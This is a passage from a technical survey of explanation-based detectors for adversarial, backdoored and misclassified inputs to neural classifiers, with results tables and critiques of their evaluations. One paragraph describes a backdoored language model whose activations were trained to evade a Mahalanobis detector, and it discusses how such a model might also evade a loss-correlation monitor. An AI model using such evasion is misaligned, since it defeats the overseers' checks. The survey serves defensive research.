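| Carlini-Wagner | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| DeepFool | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Boundary | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| JSMA | 0.986 | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| PGD | 0.970 | 0.958 | 0.999 | 0.879 |
| FGSM | 0.972 | 0.770 | 0.997 | 0.796 |

When the detectors know the attack, ML-LOO's lead over LID looks small, but it matters at low false positive rates. At an FPR of 1%, ML-LOO catches 96% of PGD images and LID 52%. (LID's AUROC of 0.97 against PGD is also far above the 0.68 that Yun and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with another network, also after training on the attack.)

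Detectors transfer well between attacks designed to find small perturbations, but poorly to the other two attacks. When ML-LOO is trained on Carlini-Wagner alone, the share of FGSM images it detects at an FPR of 1% drops from 82% to 4%. Attacks of varying confidence are also harder to detect. Yang and colleagues set the confidence of the Carlini-Wagner attack at random for each image, then trained and tested the detectors on the resulting images. ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.84, while LID and Mahalanobis both had about 0.65.

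In a test where the attacker took the detector into account, the attack fooled both the classifier and ML-LOO on 36% of images, with perturbations more than three times as large as an ordinary attack needs. ML-LOO's main practical drawback is the amount of computation it requires. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the classifier has to run about 3,000 times to check one image, and a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph would take about 150,000 runs. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of pixels instead.

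### Rebuilding normal explanations

A detector can also learn what normal explanations look like without seeing any attacks. Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, did this with saliency maps, which record how the score of the predicted class would respond to a small change in each pixel. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the saliency map of every training image and sort the maps by predicted class.
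2. For each class, train a small network to compress its maps and rebuild them.
3. Compute the map of a new image, rebuild it with the network for the predicted class, and flag the image if the error is too large.

If an attack makes the classifier label a 3 as an 8, the network for 8 must rebuild a map unlike those it was trained on, and should do so poorly. For handwritten digits, each map has 784 values, which the network compresses into 64 neurons.

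Ko and Lim tested the method only on MNIST. With perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, the average AUROC over the ten classes was 0.958 against FGSM and 0.994 against both PGD and MIM, a variant of PGD that builds up momentum from step to step. With perturbations half as large, the average fell to 0.930 against FGSM and 0.972 against PGD. One set of networks handled all three attacks, which is an advantage over detectors that need examples of each attack.

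Their accuracy figures are less informative. Accuracy against the strongest PGD attack was 0.99, but the test contained 69,823 adversarial images and 10,000 clean ones, so a detector that flagged every image would have scored 0.87. The method would probably not do as well on photographs, because the knowledge matrix, which also consists largely of gradients with respect to pixels, gave worse results on CIFAR-10 than the penultimate activations did.

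### Words with too much influence

Attackers have less freedom with text than with images, because slightly changing the numbers that represent a word generally does not produce another word. One common attack, PWWS, replaces words with synonyms, starting with the words that most affect the classifier's output and stopping as soon as the label changes. A film review might keep its meaning for a human reader while the classifier's label changes from negative to positive.

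Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, adapted the SHAP detector of Fidel and colleagues to this attack. They calculated the SHAP value of each of the first 100 words for every class, which gives 200 numbers for a positive-or-negative classifier, and trained a detector on these numbers. The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word.

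Their measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate. The best detector on each dataset scored 0.96 on IMDb film reviews, 0.94 on Yelp reviews, 0.91 on AG News articles and 0.77 on SST-2, a set of short film reviews. The published scores of an earlier detector, which looks for rare words, were 0.77 on IMDb and 0.63 on SST-2. The Yelp result comes from a dataset of only 940 texts, a fifth of them used for testing.

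Huber and colleagues also tried detectors on datasets they hadn't trained on:

| Trained on | Tested on IMDb | Tested on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | – | 0.56 |
| SST-2 | 0.42 | – |
| Yelp | 0.71 | 0.66 |

They call these results promising, but half the texts in each dataset were adversarial. Flagging every text would therefore give a precision of 0.5, a true positive rate of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. Only one of the four transfers has a higher F1 score, and it is only slightly higher.

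A simpler possible explanation for the good scores is that the detector picks out low-confidence predictions without using the pattern of individual words. It can infer the classifier's confidence from the sum of the SHAP values, and PWWS probably leaves many attacked texts with low confidence because it stops so early.

One result fits this suspicion. On AG News, a linear detector scored only 0.67, while nonlinear ones scored about 0.9. If clean articles have probabilities close to (1, 0) or (0, 1) for two topics and attacked ones are close to (0.5, 0.5), the attacked ones lie between the two clean groups, and no weighted sum can separate them from both. A comparison with plain softmax confidence would settle this, but Huber and colleagues don't report one. They trained and tested only with PWWS, and expect that attacks that paraphrase whole sentences could be harder to detect.

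### Patterns in network traffic

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines SHAP values with the rebuilding method. The classifier labels traffic from household and industrial devices as benign or malicious, using 39 features such as the number of packets, the protocol and the time between packets. An attacker alters the features of malicious traffic so that the classifier labels it benign.

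The autoencoder was trained to reconstruct the SHAP values of unaltered traffic only. The detector flags an input if the reconstruction error exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors on held-out unaltered traffic. It wrongly flagged 45 of 10,000 unaltered inputs. Out of 10,000 adversarial inputs per attack, it missed 52 made with FGSM, 96 with DeepFool and none with PGD. A comparison detector trained on FGSM examples wrongly flagged 265 unaltered inputs and missed 3,351 of the DeepFool inputs.

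These scores are excellent, but "clean" here means malicious traffic that nobody had altered, according to the formula that defines the autoencoder's training data. If the clean test inputs follow the same definition, the false alarm rate of 0.45% was measured without any benign traffic.

That gap could be serious, because a malicious flow that passes for benign should have SHAP values similar to those of real benign traffic. An autoencoder trained only on malicious patterns would reconstruct such a flow badly, but it might reconstruct real benign traffic just as badly. In the worst case, the detector would flag nearly everything the classifier labels benign.

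Sharma and colleagues also examined which features gained influence under attack. For example, the time between packets rose from 33rd to 4th in the feature ranking under PGD. However, the published SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool are identical to the last digit across all 39 features. Two different attacks are very unlikely to produce identical values, so one column is probably a copy of the other.

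### AmI and the parts of a face

In face recognition, people can name the features that ought to matter. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built a detector called AmI on the idea that a correct identification should depend on attributes a person can recognise, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, while an attack works through other features. Neurons tied to these attributes are called witnesses. As *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) describes, AmI finds them with two tests and keeps the neurons that pass both. The detector works as follows:

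1. Replace one attribute, such as the nose, in a set of photos and note which neurons change. Then keep the nose while changing the rest of the face, and note which neurons stay the same. The neurons on both lists are the witnesses for "nose".
2. Run a new photo through the network as usual.
3. Run it again while strengthening the activations of the witnesses and weakening those of other neurons.
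4. Flag the photo if the two runs give different names.

The strengthening step changes a witness's activation v to

v′ = s · v + (1 − exp(−(v − min) / (βσ))) · v

Here min and σ are the minimum and the standard deviation of the activations, s is 1.15 by default, and a smaller β gives a stronger effect. If a witness's activation is three standard deviations above the minimum, the formula multiplies it by 1.20 with the default β of 60, by 1.46 with β = 8, and by 1.60 with β = 5. Weakening multiplies the activation v of any non-witness neuron by exp(−(v − μ)/(ασ)) if v exceeds the witnesses' mean μ. With the default α of 100, this has little effect, since a neuron three standard deviations above the mean loses only 3% of its activation.

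Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of images from seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.91% of unaltered ones. The result attracted attention because it seemed to show that human understanding of faces could help a machine detect adversarial images.

A few months later, Carlini (2019) reduced AmI's detection rate to 0% in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* He used an ordinary attack on the network that did not target the detector and could settle on any wrong name. AmI misses an attacked photo whenever both runs give the same wrong name, and nothing in its design prevents that.

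Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, tried to reproduce AmI's original figures with the published code. One of the attacks adds a printed patch to the photo. Against one version of this attack, they measured a detection rate of 0.19 with the default settings, compared with the published 0.97. Against a second version, they measured 0.40, compared with 0.98.

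Ma and Ye could match the published rates only by choosing β separately for each attack. β had to be 8 for the patch attacks, 12 for FGSM, 14 for BIM, and 16.5 and 19 for two attacks that add patterned glasses. They conclude that the high published rates come from such tuning, which the original work doesn't mention. An operator couldn't tune β this way, because the right value depends on an attack that they haven't yet identified.

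### How false alarms can stay hidden

Lowering β seems to rescue AmI. Ma and Ye took three images made with the Carlini-Wagner attack that AmI had missed at the default setting, and with β = 5 it caught all three. But a stronger intervention can change the label of any photo, attacked or not. The full results show how often this happened:

| Original label | Label after strengthening | Flagged? | β = 60 | β = 5 |
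|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same | No | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Different | Yes | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Same | No | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Different, also wrong | Yes | 6 | 1,320 |

With β = 5, AmI flags all 1,320 images that fooled the classifier, but also 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that did not. If it were tested only on the first group, its detection rate would be perfect, but so would that of a detector that flags every image. If AmI also flagged 92% of ordinary photos, and one photo in 1,000 were adversarial, about 0.11% of the flagged photos would be adversarial, compared with 0.1% of photos picked at random.

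The correctly labeled images were failed attacks rather than untouched photos, so some operators might want to flag them. But a setting that changes the label of 92% of them would probably change the labels of ordinary photos too. The intervention also changed the labels of all 1,320 fooled images from one wrong name to another, which undermines the idea that AmI brings out the true features of a face.

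The two columns aren't directly comparable. The original label doesn't depend on β, yet only 13 of 4,264 images fooled the classifier in one run, compared with 1,320 of 6,705 in the other. The runs must have used different sets of images, and 13 is too few to judge the default setting.

Ma and Ye also criticise the original evaluation for testing only adversarial images, but Tao and colleagues did report a 9.91% false alarm rate. Still, a single false alarm rate can't describe a detector that needs a different β for each attack. An informative test has to measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate at one setting that is used for every attack.

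Ma and Ye found that results also varied with the operating system and the software framework. One attack made the classifier mistake person 1997 for person 32. The strengthened network classified the image as person 845 on Windows and person 722 on a Mac, so AmI raised an alarm. On Linux, the network classified it as person 32 again, and AmI missed the attack. But the comparison included at most four attacked images per system, and the frameworks used separately trained versions of the network, so these results only hint at a problem.

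### Which training images support the answer

Instead of crediting parts of the input, an explanation can credit the training examples that led the classifier to its answer. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a new input would change if one training example z counted slightly more during training:

I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients ∇L measure how the two losses change with each weight of the network, and the Hessian H measures how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights. Suppose a network has a single weight, the gradients are 3 and 4, and H is 2. The influence is then −(3 × 4)/2 = −6. Because the influence is negative, giving this training example more weight in training would lower the loss on x, so the example is helpful. An example with a positive influence is harmful.

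Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, expected the most helpful training images to be close to a clean input in the penultimate layer, and further from an adversarial one. Their detector has four steps:

1. Take the label that the classifier gives the new image, and find the training images that are most helpful and most harmful to it. The number of each ranged from 30 to 500.
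2. Measure the distance from the new image's activations to those of each selected training image.
3. Record each selected image's rank among the new image's nearest neighbours.
4. Give the distances and ranks to a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images.

A simplified calculation shows why helpful images should be close by. If only the weights W of the final layer count and H is the identity matrix, the formula becomes

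I = −[(p − y) · (p′ − y′)] · [h · h′]

Here p holds the class probabilities of the new image, y has a 1 for its predicted class and 0 elsewhere, and h holds its penultimate-layer activations. The primed symbols are the same quantities for the training image. The first bracket is always positive if the two images have the same label, and the second is large if they activate the same neurons strongly. The most helpful training images for an image labelled "bear" are therefore mostly bears with similar activations. If the image is really an altered ape, even those bears' activations may be some distance from its own.

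The detector had these AUROCs on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 classifier. EAD is a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that limits the sum of the changes to all pixels.

| Test attack | Seen, all layers | Seen, penultimate only | Unseen, all layers | Unseen, penultimate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.798 | 0.980 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.844 | 0.990 |
| PGD | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.817 | 0.939 |
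| EAD | 0.951 | 0.881 | 0.700 | 0.870 |

For the "unseen" columns, the detector was trained only on FGSM. Using every layer improves detection of most known attacks but makes transfer to new ones much worse, probably because the additional layers let the logistic regression learn details specific to FGSM. The version that uses only the penultimate layer does almost as well on new attacks as on known ones, though it transferred less well on CIFAR-100, where it scored 0.93 against Carlini-Wagner but only 0.79 against DeepFool.

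It is less clear how much the influence functions contribute. Against DeepFool, the distance to helpful images alone gave an AUROC of 0.998, the same as all the measurements together. By the calculation above, the helpful images are mostly training images of the predicted class, so the detector may work much like one that measures the distance to that class directly. Mahalanobis distance scored a little lower, at 0.965, but it uses a class mean instead of individual images. A closer comparison would replace the most helpful images with the nearest images of the predicted class, which take far less computation to find.

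The amount of computation is the main obstacle to using the method, since every new input requires an influence calculation for each training image. To finish their tests, Cohen and colleagues used only 10,000 of the 49,000 training images for this calculation.

They also report that a detector-aware attack lowered the detector's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 91%. But this attack kept the altered image close to the training images that had supported its original label. When an image of an ape was altered to be labelled "bear", for example, the attack kept it close to training images of apes, while the detector measures its distance to training images of bears. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that the detector is robust.

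### Comparing how losses move together

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* does not need the Hessian or the original training data, only a set of trusted inputs that the network is known to process normally. The method changes the network's weights in small steps, following a random walk that stays close to their trained values. At each step it records the loss on every trusted input and on the new input, using the network's original answers as labels.

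If the classifier relies on the same features for the new image as for trusted photos of bears, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the correlation between these series of losses, averaged over the trusted inputs or over the best-matching class, and a low correlation is suspicious. For small changes to the weights, the covariance of two losses is approximately

∇L(x)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

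Here I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control the random walk. Apart from the sign and the added constants, this expression is the influence function, so the random walk can estimate it without inverting H.

The AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98 against four attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier come from a version that receives all the test images at once. It also compares the test images with each other, places similar ones together on a map, and measures each one's distance to its ten nearest trusted images. Comparing test images with each other helps when many attacked images arrive together, because they can form their own group. An operator who must judge each image as it arrives can't make this comparison, and the published results against these attacks don't include the version that works on single images.

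That version was tested on OOD inputs, with weaker results. For a CIFAR-10 classifier and unfamiliar classes close to the known ones, its AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.880 for softmax confidence and 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour score. The method took about 120 milliseconds per image with 2,000 steps of the random walk and 15 milliseconds with 250 steps.

The strongest argument for the method is that it doesn't rely on activations, which an attacker may be able to disguise. One experiment used a language model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a certain phrase in the prompt. Further training had made the model's activations hard to distinguish from normal ones with a Mahalanobis detector, which had an AUROC of only 0.66, while the correlation of losses detected the backdoor perfectly. This training targeted only the first detector, so a fair comparison would also need a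 model trained to keep its losses correlated with those of trusted inputs.

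## Rules and cluster paths extracted from activations

SHAP signatures, saliency maps and influence functions explain individual predictions. Other methods group inputs by the activations they produce in the network. A detector can then judge a new input by its group, for example by how often the classifier misclassified earlier members or by how few there were.

### Reading rules off a decision tree

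Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, started from the idea that much of a network's logic lies in which neurons are on (activation above zero) and which are off. Their tool, Prophecy, turns such patterns into rules. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe the current version, which works as follows:

1. Run a set of inputs through the classifier and record one layer's activations, or only whether each neuron is on or off.
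2. Label each input with the classifier's answer, or with "right" or "wrong".
3. Train a decision tree to predict this label. Each branching point tests one neuron, so each path from the root to a leaf is a list of conditions.
4. Keep the paths whose training inputs all have the same label. Each of these is a rule, and its support is the number of training inputs that satisfy it.
5. Measure the rule's precision and recall (another name for the true positive rate) on held-out data. For some rules, a solver can also try to prove that there are no exceptions.

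The 2019 work includes an example small enough to check by hand. A network has inputs x₁ and x₂, and the two neurons in its first hidden layer have the activations

n₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), n₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The second hidden layer computes max(0, 0.5n₁ − 0.2n₂) and max(0, −0.5n₁ + 0.1n₂), and the network chooses class 1 if the first of these is larger. Five inputs give:

| Input | n₁ | n₂ | Class 1? |
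|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 (on) | 0 (off) | Yes |
| (1, −1) | 2 (on) | 0 (off) | Yes |
| (1, 0) | 1 (on) | 1 (on) | Yes |
| (4, 3) | 1 (on) | 7 (on) | No |
| (0, 1) | 0 (off) | 1 (on) | No |

The rule "if n₁ is on and n₂ is off, the answer is class 1" has a support of 2. It is provably correct because under these conditions the second layer's activations are 0.5n₁ and 0, and the first is always larger.

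When both neurons are on, the network may or may not choose class 1, so on/off patterns give no rule. The current version of Prophecy can also use thresholds on the activations. The rule "if n₁ > 0 and n₂ ≤ 4, the answer is class 1" fits all five inputs and has a support of 3. But it is false in general. The input (1.75, 1.25) gives n₁ = 0.5 and n₂ = 3, and the network does not choose class 1.

### What a proof covers

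Gopinath and colleagues (2025) applied the tool to a classifier of handwritten digits. One rule for wrong answers uses five of the 32 neurons in the penultimate layer, with values taken before the step that replaces negatives with zero. Without its redundant conditions, it reads:

if a₁ ≤ −1.73, a₂ ≤ 5.02, a₄ > 0.70, a₅ > −3.60 and a₇ ≤ 3.86, the answer is wrong

The rule's support is 54 misclassified training images, about half of the total. On held-out images, its precision was 80% and its recall 30%. That precision is high for such rare errors, but it may be based on very few images. For example, 12 real errors among 15 flagged images would give 80%.

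No solver can prove this rule, because that would require the true label of every possible image. A solver can only prove rules about the classifier's predictions. The solver took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the prediction "5", which had a support of 4,332. However, little remained to prove, because the rule directly constrains the output neurons, requiring the output for 5 to exceed 2,202 and eight of the other nine to stay below 1,779. For a rule in the penultimate layer about the prediction "2", the solver excluded six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the rest.

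These proofs also cover only the region where pixel values and activations stay within the ranges of the training images that satisfy the rule. An altered 3 that the classifier labels "5" does not violate a rule for the answer "5". When proofs failed in the earlier work, the solver sometimes produced an image that fitted a rule's on/off pattern but got a different answer. Gopinath and colleagues (2019) regard such images as potential adversarial inputs, so an adversarial input can have the same pattern as ordinary ones.

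### Rules as a run-time check

To check new inputs, Prophecy trains one decision tree at each of several layers, using the model's right and wrong answers. A new input satisfies one rule in each tree, and that rule counts as a vote for "right" or "wrong". The majority decides, and a tie means "uncertain".

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tested this check on a CIFAR-10 classifier that misclassified 1,955 of 10,000 test images. They compared it with SelfChecker, which estimates the density of each class at several layers and raises an alarm if the estimates at most layers indicate a class other than the predicted one.

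| Detector | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecy | 9.5% | 1.1% | 67% |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 73% | 19% | 49% |
| SelfChecker | 64% | 3.0% | 84% |

(The published TPR and FPR for Prophecy are 4.9% and 2.3% in the first row and 74% and 17.9% in the second. These appear to swap real and false alarms, because the underlying counts imply 1,860 and 2,043 classifier errors instead of 1,955. The table swaps them back.)

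Like SENA, Prophecy has few misclassified training examples to learn from. Balancing right and wrong answers in the training data helps Prophecy find most errors, but then half its alarms are false. SelfChecker does much better, though it also examines more layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using rules. Prophecy is faster, checking the 10,000 images in 26 seconds, while SelfChecker took 23 minutes.

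Rules learned from few examples can be worthless. Gopinath and colleagues (2025) also tried CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, on photos of cars and trucks. They had only 97 wrong answers, and the layer they used has 263,168 activations. The best rule for wrong answers had a precision of 100% in training but 36% on test images. The published percentages imply that 33% of the test answers were wrong, so the rule was hardly better than picking images at random. The rule for right answers had a precision of 67%, the same as the share of right answers in the test. With so many activations and so few images, a tree can easily find conditions that fit by coincidence.

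Rules work better when most errors have a single cause. *AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used them against backdoors in image classifiers. The attacker adds images with a small white square to the training data so that the classifier gives a chosen answer whenever the square appears. Prophecy's rules for wrong answers caught 86% of images with the square on MNIST, 83% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on a traffic-sign dataset, with false positive rates below 2%.

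The detector was trained on images with the same square. For MNIST it used 1,250 of them, and its detection rate fell to 54% when it had only 50. These results therefore provide little evidence of how well it detects unseen attacks, and Usman and colleagues did not test small perturbations such as those made by PGD.

### Grouping activations without labels

Prophecy needs to know which training answers were wrong. The method of Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, forms its groups from activations alone:

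1. Record the activations of the training inputs at several layers.
2. Divide each layer's activation vectors into K clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats.
3. For a new input, find the nearest centre at each layer and write down the cluster numbers in order, such as 2→5→1. This sequence is the input's cluster path.

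A person can then look at other images with the same path to see what they have in common. To find the path, the method only has to keep the cluster centres, not every training activation as nearest-neighbour explanations do.

The purity of a path is the share of its inputs that belong to its most common true class. If n(γ) inputs follow path γ and n(γ, j) of them belong to class j, then

purity(γ) = maxⱼ n(γ, j) / n(γ)

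A path with 90 cats and 10 dogs has a purity of 0.9. The overall purity is the average over all paths, weighted by the number of inputs in each.

### Cats, dogs and coloured patches

Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested whether paths can reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong feature. They added a coloured patch to CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs. In 90% of the images the patch was red for a cat and blue for a dog. A small network trained on these images learned the colours instead of the animals, so its accuracy fell from 96.5% on similar test images to 54% when the patch colours were random.

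They then clustered the activations of 10,000 images at four layers, with two clusters at each of the first three and three at the last. Almost all the images followed one of three paths:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue on 4,576 | 0.99 |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Red on 4,567 | 0.99 |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed | 0.51 |

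The first two paths correspond even more closely to the patch colour than to the animal. The third contains images whose colour was no use to the network, and its even split is a reason to distrust the network's answers for those images.

The second and third paths differ only at the last layer, so the first three layers merely separate blue patches from all others. The last layer consists of the logits, so softmax confidence might have singled out the mixed group just as well. Kroeger and Bindschaedler used three clusters at that layer because the third group kept appearing when they tried different numbers of clusters, and it might not have appeared with only two.

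Purity alone wouldn't have exposed the problem. It was 0.96 on the ordinary test images and 0.54 on those with random colours, in both cases almost the same as the classifier's accuracy. A path can be nearly pure because its images share a patch colour, and someone has to look at the images to notice this.

### How fine the groups should be

A summary of the network is useful only if it preserves what determines the answer. Kroeger and Bindschaedler measure this as faithfulness: they train a random forest to predict the classifier's answer from the path alone, and count how often it succeeds. They tested a network that sorts celebrity portraits into four hair colours and "bald", with five clusters at each of the first three layers and a varying number at the last:

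| Clusters at the last layer | Possible paths | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 78% |
| 5 | 625 | 81% |
| 10 | 1,250 | 88% |
| 15 | 1,875 | about 90% |

The last layer again consists of the logits, which determine the classifier's answer exactly. The missing 10% is therefore information lost in the grouping.

Finer groups are more faithful and usually purer, but there are more of them and each has fewer examples. Part of the gain in purity is automatic, because a path with one image has a purity of 1 whatever the image shows. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Kroeger and Bindschaedler used 20 clusters at each of three layers and 100 at the last. This allows 800,000 paths, but 150,000 images used only 28,712 of them. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the images. The other paths averaged about three images each, which is too few to estimate how often the classifier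 is right on a path.

Prophecy's rules have the same problem. In an aircraft collision-avoidance network, Gopinath and colleagues (2019) found a rule at one layer that covered 109,417 inputs. When they also required a fixed on/off pattern at every earlier layer, they got 3,600 narrower rules that together covered 5,532 of these inputs, or about 1.5 inputs per rule.

### Rare paths as a warning

An unfamiliar input may activate the network in an unusual combination of ways and so follow a path that few training inputs took. Kroeger and Bindschaedler built an OOD detector on this idea, but it forms its clusters differently:

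1. Summarize each layer's activations by six numbers: their maximum, minimum, mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided they are) and overall length as a vector.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to these summaries for the training data. Each distribution is a cluster.
3. Assign a new input to its most likely cluster at each layer, or write −1 if its summary is too improbable even for that cluster.
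4. Flag the input if the share of training inputs with the same path is below a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1% of 10,000 training images, or 10 images. An input passes if 400 training images followed its path, but an input on the path 2→−1→1, which only three followed, triggers an alarm.

The table shows AUROC and FPR95 (lower is better), averaged over seven sets of OOD images. ODIN is a variant of softmax confidence that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input to separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

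| Familiar images | Rare paths | Softmax confidence | ODIN | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (portraits) | 0.97 / 7% | 0.85 / 55% | 0.94 / 25% | 0.83 / 71% |
| SVHN | 0.97 / 6% | 0.96 / 21% | 0.89 / 55% | 0.95 / 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 / 7% | 0.72 / 72% | 0.73 / 65% | 0.79 / 84% |

The scores are excellent, but many of the OOD images were easy to recognise as OOD. Two of the seven collections were random noise, and others paired portraits with house numbers. Another consisted of varied images from the same source that Kroeger and Bindschaedler had used to choose the number of clusters. For CIFAR-10, one collection was STL-10, which has nine of the same ten classes, so flagging a correctly labelled cat as OOD counts as a success. The comparison also leaves out the Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which outperform softmax confidence on many kinds of image.

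The scores are also not evidence that the readable k-means paths detect unfamiliar inputs. The six summary numbers don't record which neurons are active. In the toy classifier, the activations (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3) have identical summaries, although the first gets the label "cat" and the second "dog". The detector therefore seems to detect unusual overall levels of activity, and an alarm doesn't identify the features that caused it. An adversarial input with ordinary activity levels could follow a common path, but Kroeger and Bindschaedler did not test any attacks.

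## Explanations shared by correct and incorrect predictions

Explanations are often called "mixed" when they don't clearly separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, but the word has three meanings with different consequences for detection.

It can refer to a single explanation that contains evidence for two classes, such as the altered car's SHAP signature, which has both car rows and a cat patch. This conflict is a useful warning if it is rare among correct answers. But some correct answers also have it, since a photo of a cat in a car should contain evidence for both classes.

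"Mixed explanation" can also refer to a pattern that occurs with both correct and incorrect predictions, like the cluster path with almost equal numbers of cats and dogs. Each explanation may be consistent in itself. If an ordinary bear photo and an altered ape photo both produce strong evidence for "bear" and none for "ape", their explanations don't distinguish them. From here on, "mixed explanation" has this meaning.

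Finally, "shared explanation" can refer to the explanation of a whole class, made by combining the explanations of every input the classifier assigned to that class, including those it misclassified. An explanation of the class "bear" then describes the inputs that the classifier labels as bears, some of which may not be bears.

### What a shared pattern is worth as a warning

Suppose a classifier gets 600 of 10,000 inputs wrong. One explanation pattern occurs in 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs, and 100 of those 1,000 are errors. The error rate is 10% with the pattern and 6% overall, so the pattern does carry some information. The likelihood ratio measures how much:

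LR = share of errors with the pattern / share of correct answers with the pattern

LR = (100/600) / (900/9,400) = 16.7% / 9.6% ≈ 1.74

The pattern is only 1.7 times as common among errors as among correct answers. A detector that rejects inputs with this pattern catches one error in six, but it also rejects nine correct answers for every error it catches. The 9,000 inputs it accepts contain 500 errors, so the error rate among accepted answers falls only from 6% to 5.6%.

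The ratio also shows how far the pattern is from being useful:

odds of an error with the pattern = LR × odds of an error overall

Here the overall odds are 600 to 9,400. For half of all alarms to be real, the likelihood ratio would have to be 9,400/600, or about 15.7. Independent likelihood ratios multiply, so an input with five independent patterns of this strength would just reach that ratio, but patterns from a single network are unlikely to be independent.

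A likelihood ratio holds only for a particular mix of errors. An attacker who adds 100 adversarial inputs raises the ratio to 3.0 if they all show the pattern and lowers it to 1.5 if none do.

### Class explanations that include mistakes

Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025), in *Extending XReason*, built a detector that compares a new input with the combined explanation of its predicted class. Their tool, XReason+, explains XGBoost and LightGBM models, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. These models have no hidden layers, so the results don't carry over directly to neural networks. The method has four steps:

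1. For each training input, find a minimal set of features that guarantees the model's answer.
2. For each class, combine the sets of all training inputs that the model assigned to it.
3. Use clustering to find a typical range of values for each feature in the combined set.
4. For a new input, find its own minimal set. Count the features that are missing from the class's set or have values outside the typical range, and divide by the number of features in the input's set.

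If a new input's explanation has four features, one missing from the class's set and another out of range, the score is 0.5.

The second step selects inputs by their predicted class instead of their true class. Suppose benign connections have between 2 and 10 packets, but the model also labelled an attack with 40 packets "benign". If the clustering keeps that value, the range becomes 2 to 40, and a later attack with 35 packets passes the check. OpenMax and MACS avoid this by using only training images that the classifier labelled correctly, and XReason+ could do the same.

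Combining many explanations may also weaken the check for missing features. Jemaa and colleagues tested the tool on network traffic with 18 features and 20,655 training records. Across thousands of records, almost every feature probably appears in at least one explanation for each class, so few would count as missing.

XReason+ also generated the attack, which changed the model's answer for 2,821 of 8,853 test records. The detector flagged 1,731 of these, or 61%. This figure is hard to interpret because Jemaa and colleagues give no false positive rate. If the detector also flagged 35% of unaltered records, its likelihood ratio would be about 1.74, as in the example above.

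### The size of a guaranteed explanation

The size of a minimal set of features can also serve as a warning. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which computes such sets for neural image classifiers. As long as the pixels in the set keep their values, no change of up to ε in the others can alter the classifier's label. To find the set, VeriX+ starts with the pixels that seem to matter least and uses a solver to check which ones can vary without altering the label. The remaining pixels form the explanation. None of them is superfluous, though checking the pixels in a different order might have given a smaller set.

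Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is 1 higher than its score for "dog", and changes to three pixels can reduce this lead by up to 0.15, 0.3 and 0.9. VeriX+ can leave the first two pixels out of the explanation, because together they reduce the lead by at most 0.45, but it must keep the third. If the lead is only 0.2, VeriX+ can leave out only the first pixel, so the explanation contains the other two. A less secure prediction needs a larger explanation, so explanation size might reveal errors, though in this example it measures much the same thing as confidence.

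Wu and colleagues compared average sizes for handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, with ε = 0.05. One network had ordinary training, and the other also trained on PGD images:

| Images | Ordinary network: right / wrong | PGD-trained network: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 177 / 399 | 128 / 311 |
| Attacked | 466 / 562 | 299 / 536 |

(The averages leave out images whose label no allowed change could alter. For the PGD-trained network, these made up 52% of the unaltered images it got right.)

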